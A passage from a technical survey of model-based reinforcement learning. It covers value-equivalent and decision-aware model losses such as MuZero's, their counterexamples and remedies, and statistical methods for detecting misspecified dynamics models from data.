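Value equivalence can help even when no model in the class satisfies it exactly. In an example by Grimm and colleagues, the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it enters state 1. States 2 and 3 always lead to state 1, where the agent chooses between actions a and b. Every model in the class must make states 1 and 3 equally likely after each action. The table shows the probabilities of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3.

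| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Closest to value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

The model in the last row minimises the squared error for a single function, which is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. The model class cannot express the true probability of 0.6, but 0.5 is enough to make the agent choose a, the better action. With the maximum-likelihood model, the agent chooses b. For γ = 0.9, the real return from state 1 is 7.06 with a and 6.10 with b.

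Grimm and colleagues then compared the two training objectives on three simulated tasks. In Four Rooms, which has 68 states, an agent walks through a gridworld to a rewarding square. In Catch, which has 250 states, it moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball. The third task was cart-pole. The researchers collected data with random actions, fitted a model, planned with it and measured the resulting policy's return in the real environment.

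The experiments limited model capacity in Four Rooms and Catch by forcing each action's transitions through a small number of intermediate nodes. For cart-pole, they similarly restricted the layers of a neural network and used squared error on the next state instead of likelihood. The value-equivalence loss summed squared errors over the functions in F. Across 30 runs per setting, this loss led to better policies than maximum likelihood in Four Rooms and Catch at every capacity shown, and its advantage was greatest for the most restricted models.

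In these comparisons, F consisted of the true value functions of random policies, which an agent would not normally have. A second set of experiments instead used functions that the agent's own value estimator could represent, namely features for groups of states in Catch and randomly generated networks in cart-pole. Models trained for value equivalence again did much better than those trained with the conventional losses. Because the model classes were deliberately too small, these experiments test misspecification more directly than most comparisons of prediction and control, although only on small tasks.

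### Proper value equivalence

An agent still has to choose the set of functions F, and if F includes every function, only the true model is value equivalent. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to choose F. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function under the model as in the environment. The model therefore only has to be right about each policy's own value function when following that policy, not about arbitrary functions.

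A model that gives every policy its true value is sufficient for optimal planning, because the policy that is best under the model is also best in reality. Matching the true values of all deterministic policies is enough, since at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. But leaving out even one deterministic policy can break the guarantee, because it might be the only optimal policy and the model might undervalue it.

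Many models can meet this requirement because it allows errors that leave the values unchanged. In the three-state example, states 2 and 3 have the same value under every policy, so a model can divide the probability of 0.4 between them in any way. More generally, if part of the state, such as the background of an image, never affects any policy's value, a model can give it arbitrary dynamics. In Four Rooms, Grimm and colleagues found a model that often predicted diagonal moves, which the environment does not allow. It still gave every policy the right value because its errors cancelled out.

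How far a value-equivalent model can depart from the true environment depends on the task. Two policies may both back up the robot but use its charge differently afterwards, so they have different value functions, and the model must be accurate for both. If the rewards are known and the task has enough independent value functions, only a model with the true transitions is value-equivalent.

More models can qualify if they need correct values only for deterministic policies, which makes a small model class more likely to contain one. In Four Rooms, models trained this way led to better plans than models trained on all policies as model capacity fell. However, 68 states and four actions give about 10^41 deterministic policies, so a practical agent can train on only a few of them. MuZero approximately enforces correct values for its current policy, which is not enough to guarantee optimal planning.

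### Bisimulation

State abstraction also discards irrelevant detail, but by merging states. In bisimulation, two states belong to the same group if they give the same immediate rewards and have the same probabilities of moving to each group. The agent can then plan with groups instead of individual states. Value equivalence keeps the states fixed and compares models of how the agent moves between them.

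In the battery example, charge levels of 20%, 60% and 100% give different rewards, so bisimulation cannot merge any of them, and an exact model of the groups must still predict 20% and 100% with equal probability when the robot backs up. A value-equivalent model can predict 60% every time, because the average reward is the same. However, this simpler model can be wrong under a different reward. If the robot instead earned 1 point for having at least 50% charge, backing up would earn 0.5 points on average, but the model would predict 1.

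## Training losses for decision-aware models and where they fail

Value equivalence defines which models are good enough for planning, but a learner also needs a loss it can compute from recorded experience. One of the most prominent such losses comes from MuZero, a game-playing agent DeepMind introduced in 2019.

### How MuZero trains its model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, whose model consists of three neural networks. The first turns past observations, such as Go boards or Atari screens, into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy. To choose a move, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a growing tree of action sequences. The search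 favours actions with a high estimated value or a high probability under the policy.

Training works as follows:

1. Take a stretch of recorded play and encode its first observation as a hidden state.
2. Apply the second network five times, using the actions that the agent really took.
3. At each step, compare the predicted reward with the observed reward, the predicted value with the return that followed, and the predicted policy with the search's choices at that point.
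4. Adjust all three networks together to reduce the sum of these errors.

In board games, the return is the final result. In Atari games, it is the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state reached after them.

The loss does not compare the hidden state with an observation, so the model can leave out anything that does not help predict rewards, values or policies. Schrittwieser and colleagues link this design to value equivalence, by which they mean that a trajectory through the model earns the same total reward as the real one. Grimm and colleagues later showed that a simplified version of the loss is an upper bound on a model's error in proper value equivalence.

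MuZero matched AlphaZero, an agent that knows the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It also beat R2D2, the best model-free agent of the time, on 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, search worked as well with MuZero's learned model as with the true rules, even at 10 seconds per move, compared with 0.1 seconds in training. In Atari, extra search helped much less, and the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models may have been less accurate.

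### What the model learns

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents on cart-pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, and checked the models' value predictions against the true simulators. Predictions were very accurate over short horizons, but the error grew with each further step, even for the policy that had gathered the data and within the 5 to 10 steps that training covered. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for their own agents' policies.

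The error was larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to take. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later. This limits planning, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model undervalues it.

He et al. then tested the search with the value network replaced by random play simulated in the model, so that the results depended on the model's predictions. When the search gave all actions equal initial weight, it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy network guided the search, it improved on the policy network alone in cart-pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than with the true simulator, and brought no improvement in Breakout.

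The policy network thus keeps the search close to the agent's usual actions, where the model is most accurate. This guards against model exploitation, much as an explicit penalty on uncertain states does. He et al. speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the agent a more powerful representation of values and policies. The Go results are compatible with this view, because those searches used both the policy network and the value network.

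### Two counterexamples

Jiang showed that a loss of this kind can select a wrong model even when the model class contains the true model. The analysis uses a simplified version that keeps only the reward term. The learner starts from a recorded state, simulates the recorded actions in the model, and measures the squared difference between the predicted and observed rewards.

The first example has two steps. The first action has no effect, and the agent moves at random to one of three states, where it goes left or right.

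| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for going left | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Reward for going right | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| True probability | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Probability in the wrong model | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the recorded action is "left". The true model simulates A or C independently of what really happened, so its predicted reward is off by 1 half the time, and its average squared loss is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 1/2, which is off by 1/2, so its squared loss is 1/4. More data does not change these losses. The best policy goes left in A and right in C and always earns 1, but the wrong model predicts a value of 1/2 for this policy.

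Part of the problem is that the loss penalises the true model for its own randomness. If the learner averaged many simulated rewards before comparing them with the observed one, both models would have a loss of 1/4, so the loss still wouldn't favour the true model. This is because the models predict the same average reward for every fixed sequence of actions. They differ only on policies that look at the state before choosing an action, and the learner never simulates such a policy when computing the loss.

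The second example is deterministic and has H steps. The real environment has only one reachable state at each step, so earlier actions have no effect. The final reward is 1 for going left at the last step and 0 for going right. The wrong model stores all past actions and predicts the same rewards, except for a reward of 100 after going right at all H steps.

If the data come from random actions, this sequence appears with probability 2^(−H), or about once in a billion episodes for H = 30. Until it appears, the two models have the same loss, and a planner that uses the wrong one will go right every time and receive 0 instead of the predicted 100. This happens even though the data cover every reachable state, with both actions equally common. Maximum likelihood would rule out the wrong model after a single move to the right, because that model predicts a next state that does not occur.

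Jiang presents both failures as worst cases and cites a 2023 result by Tian and colleagues that the loss may be justified for linear systems with Gaussian noise. In both examples the model class contains the true model, so the learning bias comes from the loss rather than from misspecification.

### Calibrated losses

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* shows that the first problem extends to a family of losses that includes MuZero's loss and Farahmand's iterative value-aware loss. A loss is calibrated if minimising it gives a model with the correct expected values whenever the model class contains such a model. The paper proves that these losses, as usually computed, are uncalibrated for stochastic models.

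The robot's battery shows why. Suppose that backing up now charges it to 100% with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it at 20%, and that a state's value equals its charge. The model predicts a full charge with probability q. For each recorded transition, the learner draws one outcome from the model and compares its value with that of the real outcome. The two differ with probability

0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q

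and each difference costs 80² = 6,400. The loss is therefore lowest at q = 1. The fitted model always predicts a full charge and a value of 100, although the true average is 68.

In general, drawing a single outcome from the model adds the variance of the model's predicted value to the loss, so the learner can reduce the loss by making the model less random. The paper corrects this by drawing at least two outcomes, estimating the variance and subtracting it from the loss. For the battery, this moves the minimum to q = 0.6.

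MuZero's loss also trains the value function, for which the correction is not enough. Even if q is exactly 0.6, a simulated charge of 20% is paired with a real charge of 100% in 60% of cases. The value function therefore learns a value of 68 for both charge levels, which is the correct average but the wrong value for each level. The paper recommends using the corrected loss for the model and a standard method for the value function.

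A deterministic model has no variance, so the original loss is calibrated for it. Such a model can be enough for a single step of planning in a random environment if the state space is connected and the dynamics and values are continuous. Under these conditions, some state has exactly the average value of the possible next states, and the model can predict that state. This can fail for a battery with only two charge levels, because no state has a value between those of the two levels.

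The paper tested the losses on 1,000 small random environments, using models with limited capacity. The corrected loss reliably gave lower error in predicted values than the other losses, including a likelihood-based loss, except in nearly deterministic environments. Results were less uniform on seven difficult control tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. Deterministic models did best on the humanoid tasks. Stochastic models did better on the dog tasks even though the simulator is deterministic, possibly because a stochastic model makes it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors.

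### The record in continuous control

Value-aware losses did not transfer easily from theory to robot simulations. In 2020, Lovatto, in *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods*, reported that maximum likelihood often led to better policies at a lower computational cost. (Actor-critic methods train a policy network together with a value network.)

In 2022, Voelcker and colleagues traced such failures to two problems. First, the loss evaluates the value function at predicted states, which may lie far from the data, where the values are meaningless, so a prediction can have the right value by accident. Second, when the agent updates its value function, the model may be stuck near that accidental solution or diverge. In a pendulum task, a small neural network trained on the value-aware loss diverged soon after the first value function update.

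Their remedy uses the value function only at real states. Near the real next state s′, the error in value is approximately the slope of V multiplied by the error in the prediction ŝ. But a loss based on this product would let large errors in different parts of the state cancel out, so they square each part separately:

Σ_j (∂V/∂s_j)² · (ŝ_j − s′_j)²

This loss is squared error with a weight for each part of the state. If the value changes by 10 per metre of position and by 0.1 per unit of brightness, a squared error in position counts 10,000 times as much as an equal squared error in brightness.

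Voelcker and colleagues tested the loss in MBPO on Hopper. With the usual four-layer networks, it did no better than maximum likelihood. With much smaller networks, it kept nearly all of its performance, while maximum likelihood eventually could not keep the robot upright. It also did much better than maximum likelihood when they added 15 irrelevant, hard-to-predict numbers to the state. With 20, both methods failed because the value function no longer reflected which parts of the state mattered.

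This pattern fits the theory of misspecification, since a decision-aware loss should help most when the model cannot represent everything. However, the network size at which the loss starts to help depends on the task and is not known in advance.

Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (*λ-models*, 2023) then asked why MuZero's loss worked in practice when Farahmand's iterative loss had a reputation for instability. Much of the difference came from the architecture, because earlier tests of the iterative loss had used models that predict raw states, while MuZero predicts hidden states. When both losses were used with models that predict hidden states, they performed similarly on deterministic tasks. With strong noise added to the actions of a running humanoid, performance under MuZero's loss fell to that of a baseline with no value-aware term, while the iterative loss kept an advantage.

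The baseline trained its model only to predict the encoding of the next state (a self-prediction loss) and the reward. Adding a value-aware loss gave a decisive gain on only one of three running tasks, the humanoid. With smaller networks, MuZero's loss consistently helped on the two easier tasks, but no method learned the humanoid task at all.

### Why the remedy still needs a prediction loss

All the value-aware agents in the λ-models study also used the self-prediction loss. Without it, the iterative loss diverged on the higher-dimensional tasks. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* later found that the iterative loss was stable on its own with a newer architecture, but that performance on the humanoid was still trivial without self-prediction.

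This is likely because a value-aware loss is only as informative as the current value function, which contains little information about the task early in training or when rewards are rare. Predicting the next encoding gives the model something useful to learn from every transition.

However, the self-prediction loss brings back part of the original problem, because it penalises errors in every feature of the encoding, including those that don't affect decisions. A deterministic model minimises this loss by predicting the average next encoding, which gives the right expected value only if value is a linear function of the encoding. A reward for having at least 50% charge breaks this condition, as it did for the battery model that always predicts the average. A model too small or too simple to minimise both losses has to trade one off against the other, and their relative weights determine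 which errors remain.

Jiang also notes that the encoder determines what the model has to predict. In a random environment, the encoder can therefore lower the loss by discarding unpredictable information, even if that information matters later. A high loss may mean that the model is bad, or that a good encoder has kept information about random events.

In these agents, the value-aware loss adjusts a model that is still trained to predict. This weakens the claim that an agent can ignore everything irrelevant to its decisions, but the value-aware term is still useful, because it improves on self-prediction alone on the humanoid and with small networks.

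### Optimising return through the planner

A more direct approach is to train the model on the return obtained by using it. Joseph and colleagues did this by changing one parameter at a time. *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (2021) instead computes a gradient for all parameters at once, using a method called optimal model design.

The difficulty is that planning may take thousands of steps, and differentiating through each would be expensive. The method uses the fact that the planner's final action values Q solve an equation g(Q, θ) = 0, where θ stands for the model's parameters. The implicit function theorem then gives the effect of the model on the plan:

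dQ/dθ = −(∂g/∂Q)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂θ

Only the solution matters, not the steps that led to it. The paper derives a bound on the error in the optimal values that is tighter than the one from likelihood. It recommends the method when the agent cannot approximate the true model accurately.

The two slot machines show why such a gradient requires a smooth planner. If the agent plays B exactly when the model predicts a profit, the real return is 0 for every q below 0.8 and −3.5 for every q above it, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the agent instead plays B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(5q − 4))), the return is −1.84 at q = 0.82 and rises as q falls. Gradient ascent then lowers q past B's true value of 0.1 to 0, because any error that makes the agent play B less often raises the return. The resulting model works well for this decision, but its estimate of B would be a poor basis for decisions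 if the payoffs changed.

In 2022, Voelcker and colleagues judged that this approach and several related ones scaled no better than the original value-aware loss and had not shown strong results outside toy problems. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) extends optimal model design to teams of agents that exchange messages. It reports rewards four to six times higher on healthcare tasks and a 13% improvement in win rate on a combat benchmark. The system also changes what the agents communicate and the order in which they act, so these gains cannot be attributed to the model's training loss alone.

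Eysenbach and colleagues remove the mismatch by training the model and the policy on the same lower bound on the real return. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones. The model learns to produce transitions that look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the simulated transitions look fake. Any update to the model or the policy that raises the bound improves the guaranteed return. The practical algorithm is only loosely based on the bound, so the guarantee does not apply to it. It performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

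### Language agents

Researchers have recently applied similar ideas to agents built on large language models, whose states are passages of text. Such an agent usually learns to predict the results of its actions through next-token prediction, which maximizes the likelihood of the exact wording. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) instead rewards a predicted state for being close in meaning to the real one. A separate embedding model turns both texts into vectors, and the reward is 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise. The language model trained with this reward later chooses the agent's actions.

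The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Next-token prediction of states | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Embedding distance | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Next-token prediction, then task reward | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| Embedding distance, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

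A control that rewarded only correct formatting reached 15.1% and 32.2%, so most of the gain came from learning to predict states. But the comparison with next-token prediction does not isolate the effect of the error measure, because only the new method uses reinforcement learning and lets the model reason before it predicts.

The method trains the world model without task reward, so it is not strictly decision-aware. Like the Wasserstein distance, embedding distance penalizes near misses less than likelihood does. But a general-purpose embedding model determines which differences count, without using any information about which ones affect the task.

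### Optimistic adaptation at test time

*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) reports that planning gains from latent models of images follow a decision-based measure more closely than prediction error. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) train such models while the agent is acting and include the planner's objective in that training (*Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*). Their agents try to reach a state shown in a goal image under conditions that differ from the training data, such as darker images or new object shapes.

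An agent can update its model after each action to predict the latest transitions better. But it then learns only about the actions it chose, and may stay wrong about the ones that would reach the goal. Mete and colleagues therefore minimise

prediction loss + α · (average predicted distance to the goal over the planner's candidate plans)

The second term changes the model rather than the plans, by favouring models in which the goal looks easy to reach. Kumar and Becker proposed this idea for adaptive control in 1982.

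Adapting only the part of the model that predicts the next latent state raised success by an average of 13.5 percentage points with the combined loss and 6.9 points with prediction loss alone, across eight groups of changed conditions. In one group, where a robot pushed a block and the images were corrupted, success rose from 47.8% without adaptation to 58.3% with prediction loss and 74.0% with the combined loss. On a navigation task between two rooms, adapting with either loss reduced success from 61.0% to about 57%.

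The combined loss did not consistently improve predictions of the agent's own transitions, so the gain did not come from better predictions of them. On a block-pushing test, the success rate was 44.7% with prediction loss alone, 76.0% with the second term added to make the model optimistic, and 32.7% with that term's sign reversed to make the model pessimistic.

This optimism is the opposite of the pessimism that keeps offline agents from exploiting errors in their models. It can work here because the agent acts on its plan straight away. If the goal was farther away than the model predicted, the next transition shows the error and the prediction loss corrects it. An agent with a fixed dataset gets no such correction, so the same term would encourage the overestimates that its planner exploits.

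## Detecting a misspecified dynamics model from data

An agent with only recorded data has to use that data to detect its model's errors. It also has to distinguish errors caused by misspecification from errors that more data would remove.

### Learning curves

The most direct test is to fit the model to growing amounts of data and track its loss on held-out data. If the loss levels off above the loss that a richer model class reaches, the original class is misspecified. On the two slot machines, the single-probability model levels off at 0.471 nats per play. A class with a separate probability for each machine reaches 0.325, and more data will not remove the 0.146-nat difference.

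The first curve alone can't show that the model is misspecified, because randomness in the environment sets a minimum loss for every model. If the data came from one machine that succeeded 82% of the time, the loss would also be 0.471 nats, even though the single-probability model would be exactly right.

The result therefore depends on which classes we compare. If both lack the same input, such as a view of the battery charger behind the robot, their prediction errors both level off too high. The richer class also needs enough data to show its advantage, as the large transition table does on the windy cart-pole.

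### Residual tests

System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds models from measurements. Engineers in this field test a model by examining its residuals, the differences between observed and predicted outcomes. If the model is right, nothing known before a step helps predict the residual at that step. A correlation between residuals and past inputs means the model gets the effect of those inputs wrong. A correlation between successive residuals suggests a missing state variable, such as a gust of wind that pushes a cart the same way for several steps. With n independent residuals, a correlation above about 2/√n is unlikely to be due to chance.

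Suppose the agent has 1,000 plays of the slot machines, with successes in exactly the expected proportions. The fitted probability is again 0.82.

| Machine | Plays | Predicted successes | Observed successes | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 738 | 810 | +6.2 |
| B | 100 | 82 | 10 | −18.7 |
| Both | 1,000 | 820 | 820 | 0 |

The perfect overall agreement is no evidence for the model, because maximum likelihood fitting sets the probability so that the totals match. Splitting the records by machine shows that the model predicts 72 too many successes on one machine and 72 too few on the other. Equivalently, the residuals correlate with the choice of machine at 0.62, ten times the threshold for 1,000 plays.

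A score test can find the same error without fitting the richer class. It adds a parameter to the model, here an extra term in the log-odds of success on B, and measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes as this parameter moves away from zero. The slope equals observed minus predicted successes on B. Here it is −72, about 20 standard deviations from zero. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) builds on this test to detect changes in how a robot's actions take effect, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. A score test may miss errors that its extra parameter does not describe.

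Checking residuals for correlations can also mislead. If a model's predictions are too high at both ends of a track and too low in the middle, its residuals may have no correlation with position. In data recorded under feedback, the controller reacts to earlier disturbances, so residuals can correlate with later inputs even if the model is correct. With a million transitions, a correlation of 0.002 is statistically significant, although it may not affect any decision.

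### Calibration and simulated data

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The single-probability model passes this test, since it always predicts 82% and 82% of the plays succeed. The usual check groups cases by predicted probability, which puts both machines in one group. To find the error, we have to check calibration for each machine separately.

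For a normally distributed prediction, about 68% of outcomes should fall within one predicted standard deviation. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) tested this on a published model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, which uses the disagreement among five output networks as its measure of uncertainty. After 100 simulated steps, disagreement correlated strongly with error (a rank correlation of 0.90), but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation. Covering 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100, so a one-step check would understate the problem.

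Calibration alone does not show whether a dynamics model is misspecified, because poor calibration can have other causes. Singh traced part of the failure to layers that the five networks share, and part to code that feeds their average prediction back to all of them. Calibration can also improve without any change to the predicted states. Scaling the predicted uncertainty by a separate multiplier for each number of steps brought coverage to within ten percentage points of the target.

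Posterior predictive checks compare the records with data simulated by the model. The investigator draws parameter values from their posterior distribution (their probabilities given the data), simulates a dataset with each, and compares a chosen statistic with its value in the records. For example, the normal model of the robot's battery has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 40 points. Both match the 1,000 recorded attempts at backing up, so a check on either would pass. But about 380 of 1,000 simulated charges lie between 40% and 80%, while the records contain none in that range. The check finds only errors that affect the chosen statistic, so the statistic should be one that training has not already matched to the data.

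### Predicted and realised returns

A value-level test compares a policy's predicted return with the return it earns, so errors count only if they affect reward. In the original slot machine problem, the model predicts an average gain of 0.10 per play of B, but the true average is a loss of 3.5. This error takes few plays to notice, because three failures in a row happen 73% of the time but have a probability of 0.6% under the model.

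Comparing predicted with actual returns tests the model only on policies that the agent runs. If the model wrongly predicts that a profitable slot machine loses money, the agent declines to play, expects 0 and receives 0, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error. Errors in predicted rewards can also cancel out when the rewards are summed into a return. Even a model that predicts reward correctly may be unsafe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact needed to choose a safe action.

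Checking only the predicted rewards is an even weaker test. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on a simulated running cheetah. Models with larger errors in predicting task variables tended to earn lower returns (rank correlation −0.90), while reward errors were small and nearly constant across the models. The largest model was among the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting the task variables, and its return collapsed. These are only five related models on one task, but they show that a low reward error does not rule out misspecification.

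Vakalis also tested the effects of actions by applying the same actions from the same starting states in the environment and in three models of another type. The current running speed could be read from the models' internal states, but their predictions of how the actions would change that speed over five steps were worse than predicting no effect. A general measure of feature error could have missed this failure, because the predicted change in the internal features as a whole pointed in roughly the right direction. Five models of a third type did not fail as badly.

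When the agent cannot run a policy, it can estimate the return from its records by importance sampling. This method weights each recorded episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. If the old policy chose B at random 10% of the time, each play of B has a weight of 10 and each play of A a weight of 0. The 1,000 plays then give an estimate of

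10 × (10 × 1 − 90 × 4)/1,000 = −3.5

which contradicts the predicted gain without using the model. But as Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification*, note, the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with episode length. If the old policy chose between two actions at random, only about one episode in a million matches a given 20-step plan. Newer methods reduce this problem but rely on the Markov property, so hidden state can mislead both the model and the estimate used to check it.

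### Rules that the data never trigger

No test on logged data can find an error in states that the data do not reach. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, states this limit formally. If two models differ only where the sample has no transitions, every score that depends only on their predictions for the sampled inputs is the same for both. If each of N independent samples triggers a rule with probability r, the chance that none of them does is

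(1 − r)^N

A rule triggered with probability 0.001 therefore escapes 1,000 samples 37% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes about 3,000 samples.

The paper studies code world models, which are programs that a language model writes from a description of an environment and some recorded transitions. Once the program reproduces all the recorded transitions, a planner starts using it. In one experiment, a cart could earn a small reward on the left or a large one on the right, but a wall blocked the way to the large one. About 1% of random rollouts hit the wall. A handwritten program without the wall passed 66.7% of 300 tests with 40 rollouts each, close to the predicted 66.2% chance that none of the 40 rollouts hits the wall. A planner using this program drove into the wall in every episode and stayed there. It earned 0.02 on average, compared with 17.77 for a planner with the true dynamics.

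A stricter tolerance did not help, because the program was exactly right everywhere else. The same test always rejected a program with twice the true drag, although that error did not worsen the planner's performance.

Aguilar Martín then had two sizes of GPT-5.4 write the programs from a description that left out the wall. All 20 independent samples without a collision led to programs that passed the test and then sent the cart into the wall. When the recordings included contact with the cart's wall, or with a similar stop on a pendulum, the language models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. For a two-dimensional obstacle, none of 156 attempts recovered the region. In one of these experiments, a simple least-squares fit recovered it from every sample, so those samples contained enough information.

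The class of all programs contains the true rule, so this is not misspecification in the strict sense. But a model class that cannot express the wall would pass the same test for the same reason.

Testing a model on the states the planner visits helps, but an average over those states can still hide the error. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) describes a board game in which a tiebreak rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A model program without the rule correctly predicted every sampled transition and was right about at least 98% of the states reached in planning. The planner using it won 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for a planner using the true rules in the same role.

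In a second game, which has hidden information, replacing one of 2,000 random test games with one played by a trusted planner exposed a faulty program. An agent without a trusted planner can test its model on data from its own new policies or, as Dann and colleagues do, search for policies that expose the model's errors.

### Measuring error growth

One-step error can rank models in the wrong order. Among 57 simulators that Singh trained, one-step error had a rank correlation of −0.50 with error after 100 steps, because the simulators trained to predict one step ahead had the lowest error after one step and the highest after 100. Across a larger set of 97 simulators, including compressed copies, error after eight steps had a correlation of 0.84 with error after 100. All the simulators were tested on only four independent trajectories.

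Some measures can be computed without knowing the true trajectory. Singh ran two copies of a simulator from almost identical internal states, with the same actions, and measured how quickly they diverged. The gap grew in simulators trained to predict one step ahead and shrank in those trained on rollouts of eight or more steps. But a simulator can damp small differences and still be wrong. Of 17 simulators that were less accurate after 100 steps than a forecast of no change, 15 showed no growth in the gap.

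The ratio that Rao and colleagues use, rollout error divided by error on real inputs, has a similar weakness. A model that predicts the average state for every input has a ratio of exactly 1. In a related case, *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) reports that one method's error grew slowly because its predictions had collapsed toward the average intensive-care patient. A measure of error growth is therefore useful only alongside the error itself.

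A model's predictions can also be checked against each other. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) uses a second network to infer the robot's actions from consecutive predicted states. If the inferred actions differ from the planned ones, the plan may be exploiting an error in the model. Longer searches ended in such plans on up to half of the problems that the cross-entropy method had solved. Penalising the difference improved planning with three published models and added at most 3.1% to planning time.

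However, consistency checks do not always detect when a rollout has become unreliable. Singh tested whether predicted joint angles change as the predicted joint speeds imply. This check ranked whole simulators well, but a combined score of this kind did no better than chance at detecting when a rollout had become worse than a forecast of no change.

### Evaluating a model by its use

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers first state which decisions a model is meant to support, then test it for that use. The paper arranges existing tests in eight levels.

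| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Do predictions look realistic? | Image quality scores |
| 1 | Do they match held-out recordings? | Prediction error |
| 2 | Do they fit the instructions and the scene? | Ratings by people or language models |
| 3 | Do they obey basic physics? | Tests of contact and object permanence |
| 4 | Do different actions have the right effects? | Different actions from the same start |
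| 5 | Are predicted rewards and outcomes right? | Value error, calibration |
| 6 | Does the model rank policies correctly? | Share of policy pairs in the right order |
| 7 | Does using the model improve decisions? | Gain in real return |

They argue that good results at levels 0 to 3 should not make up for failure at the higher levels when a model is meant to guide decisions. Success at level 7 is also hard to interpret alone, because it depends on the planner and the reward model too.

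Yu and colleagues reviewed about 40 works that use world models for decisions or training data. Most reported prediction error or final task success, and only about a dozen tested how well the model ranks policies. Almost none reported the exploitability gap, which is the predicted return of a policy optimised in the model minus that policy's real return. For the original slot machine problem, the gap is 3.6.

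Full testing is expensive on physical robots, so the proposal includes a minimum version. Researchers would try different actions from a few repeated starting positions, compare three to five policies of clearly different strength, and carry out the plans the model rates highest. Five policies give only ten pairs to rank, so the ranking can catch gross failures but not small differences between models.

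The proposal contains no experiments, but Singh's results support it. He fine-tuned 18 copies of the published ANYmal model on data from a physics simulation and trained policies inside them. All 18 predicted the simulated robot's behavior better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. The original produced policies that could walk, but 13 of the copies produced policies that failed. Running an existing walking policy inside each model ranked the models well, though this was a secondary analysis.

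### After a model fails

A failed test often suggests how to enlarge the model class. If residuals depend on which machine the agent played, the model needs a separate probability for each machine. If successive residuals are correlated, the model may need memory. *EMPIRIC* (2026), which learns simulators for robot planning, instructs its agent to check where residuals occur, to compare model structures as well as parameter values, and to choose experiments that use few resources. It also warns that data used to choose a model no longer count as held-out.

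A larger model class may need more data than the agent can collect. In that case, the agent can keep its model and restrict its policies to places where the model works. In Aguilar Martín's cart experiment, the planner cut off every simulated trajectory at the point where an earlier prediction had failed. After one collision, it avoided the wall. With a two-dimensional obstacle, the method was less reliable and failed in 7 of 20 episodes in the hardest setting.

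The agent can also fit the model locally, to the states that one policy visits. An example by Dong and colleagues amounts to choosing one of ten doors, each leading to a room with ten buttons. In each room, only the button with the same number as the room gives a reward. Every model in the class assigns a button the same probability of reward in all rooms. A model fitted to equal amounts of data from all rooms assigns every button a probability of 10%, so the planner cannot tell which one to press. But one model in the class is exactly right about room 3, and with that model the agent can choose door 3 and button 3.

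Their algorithm therefore chooses the model and the policy together from finite lists, selecting the pair with the highest predicted return after subtracting two penalties. The first penalizes errors in predicted value, measured on the recorded transitions reweighted to match the states that the policy visits under the model. The second penalizes time spent where the data are too sparse.

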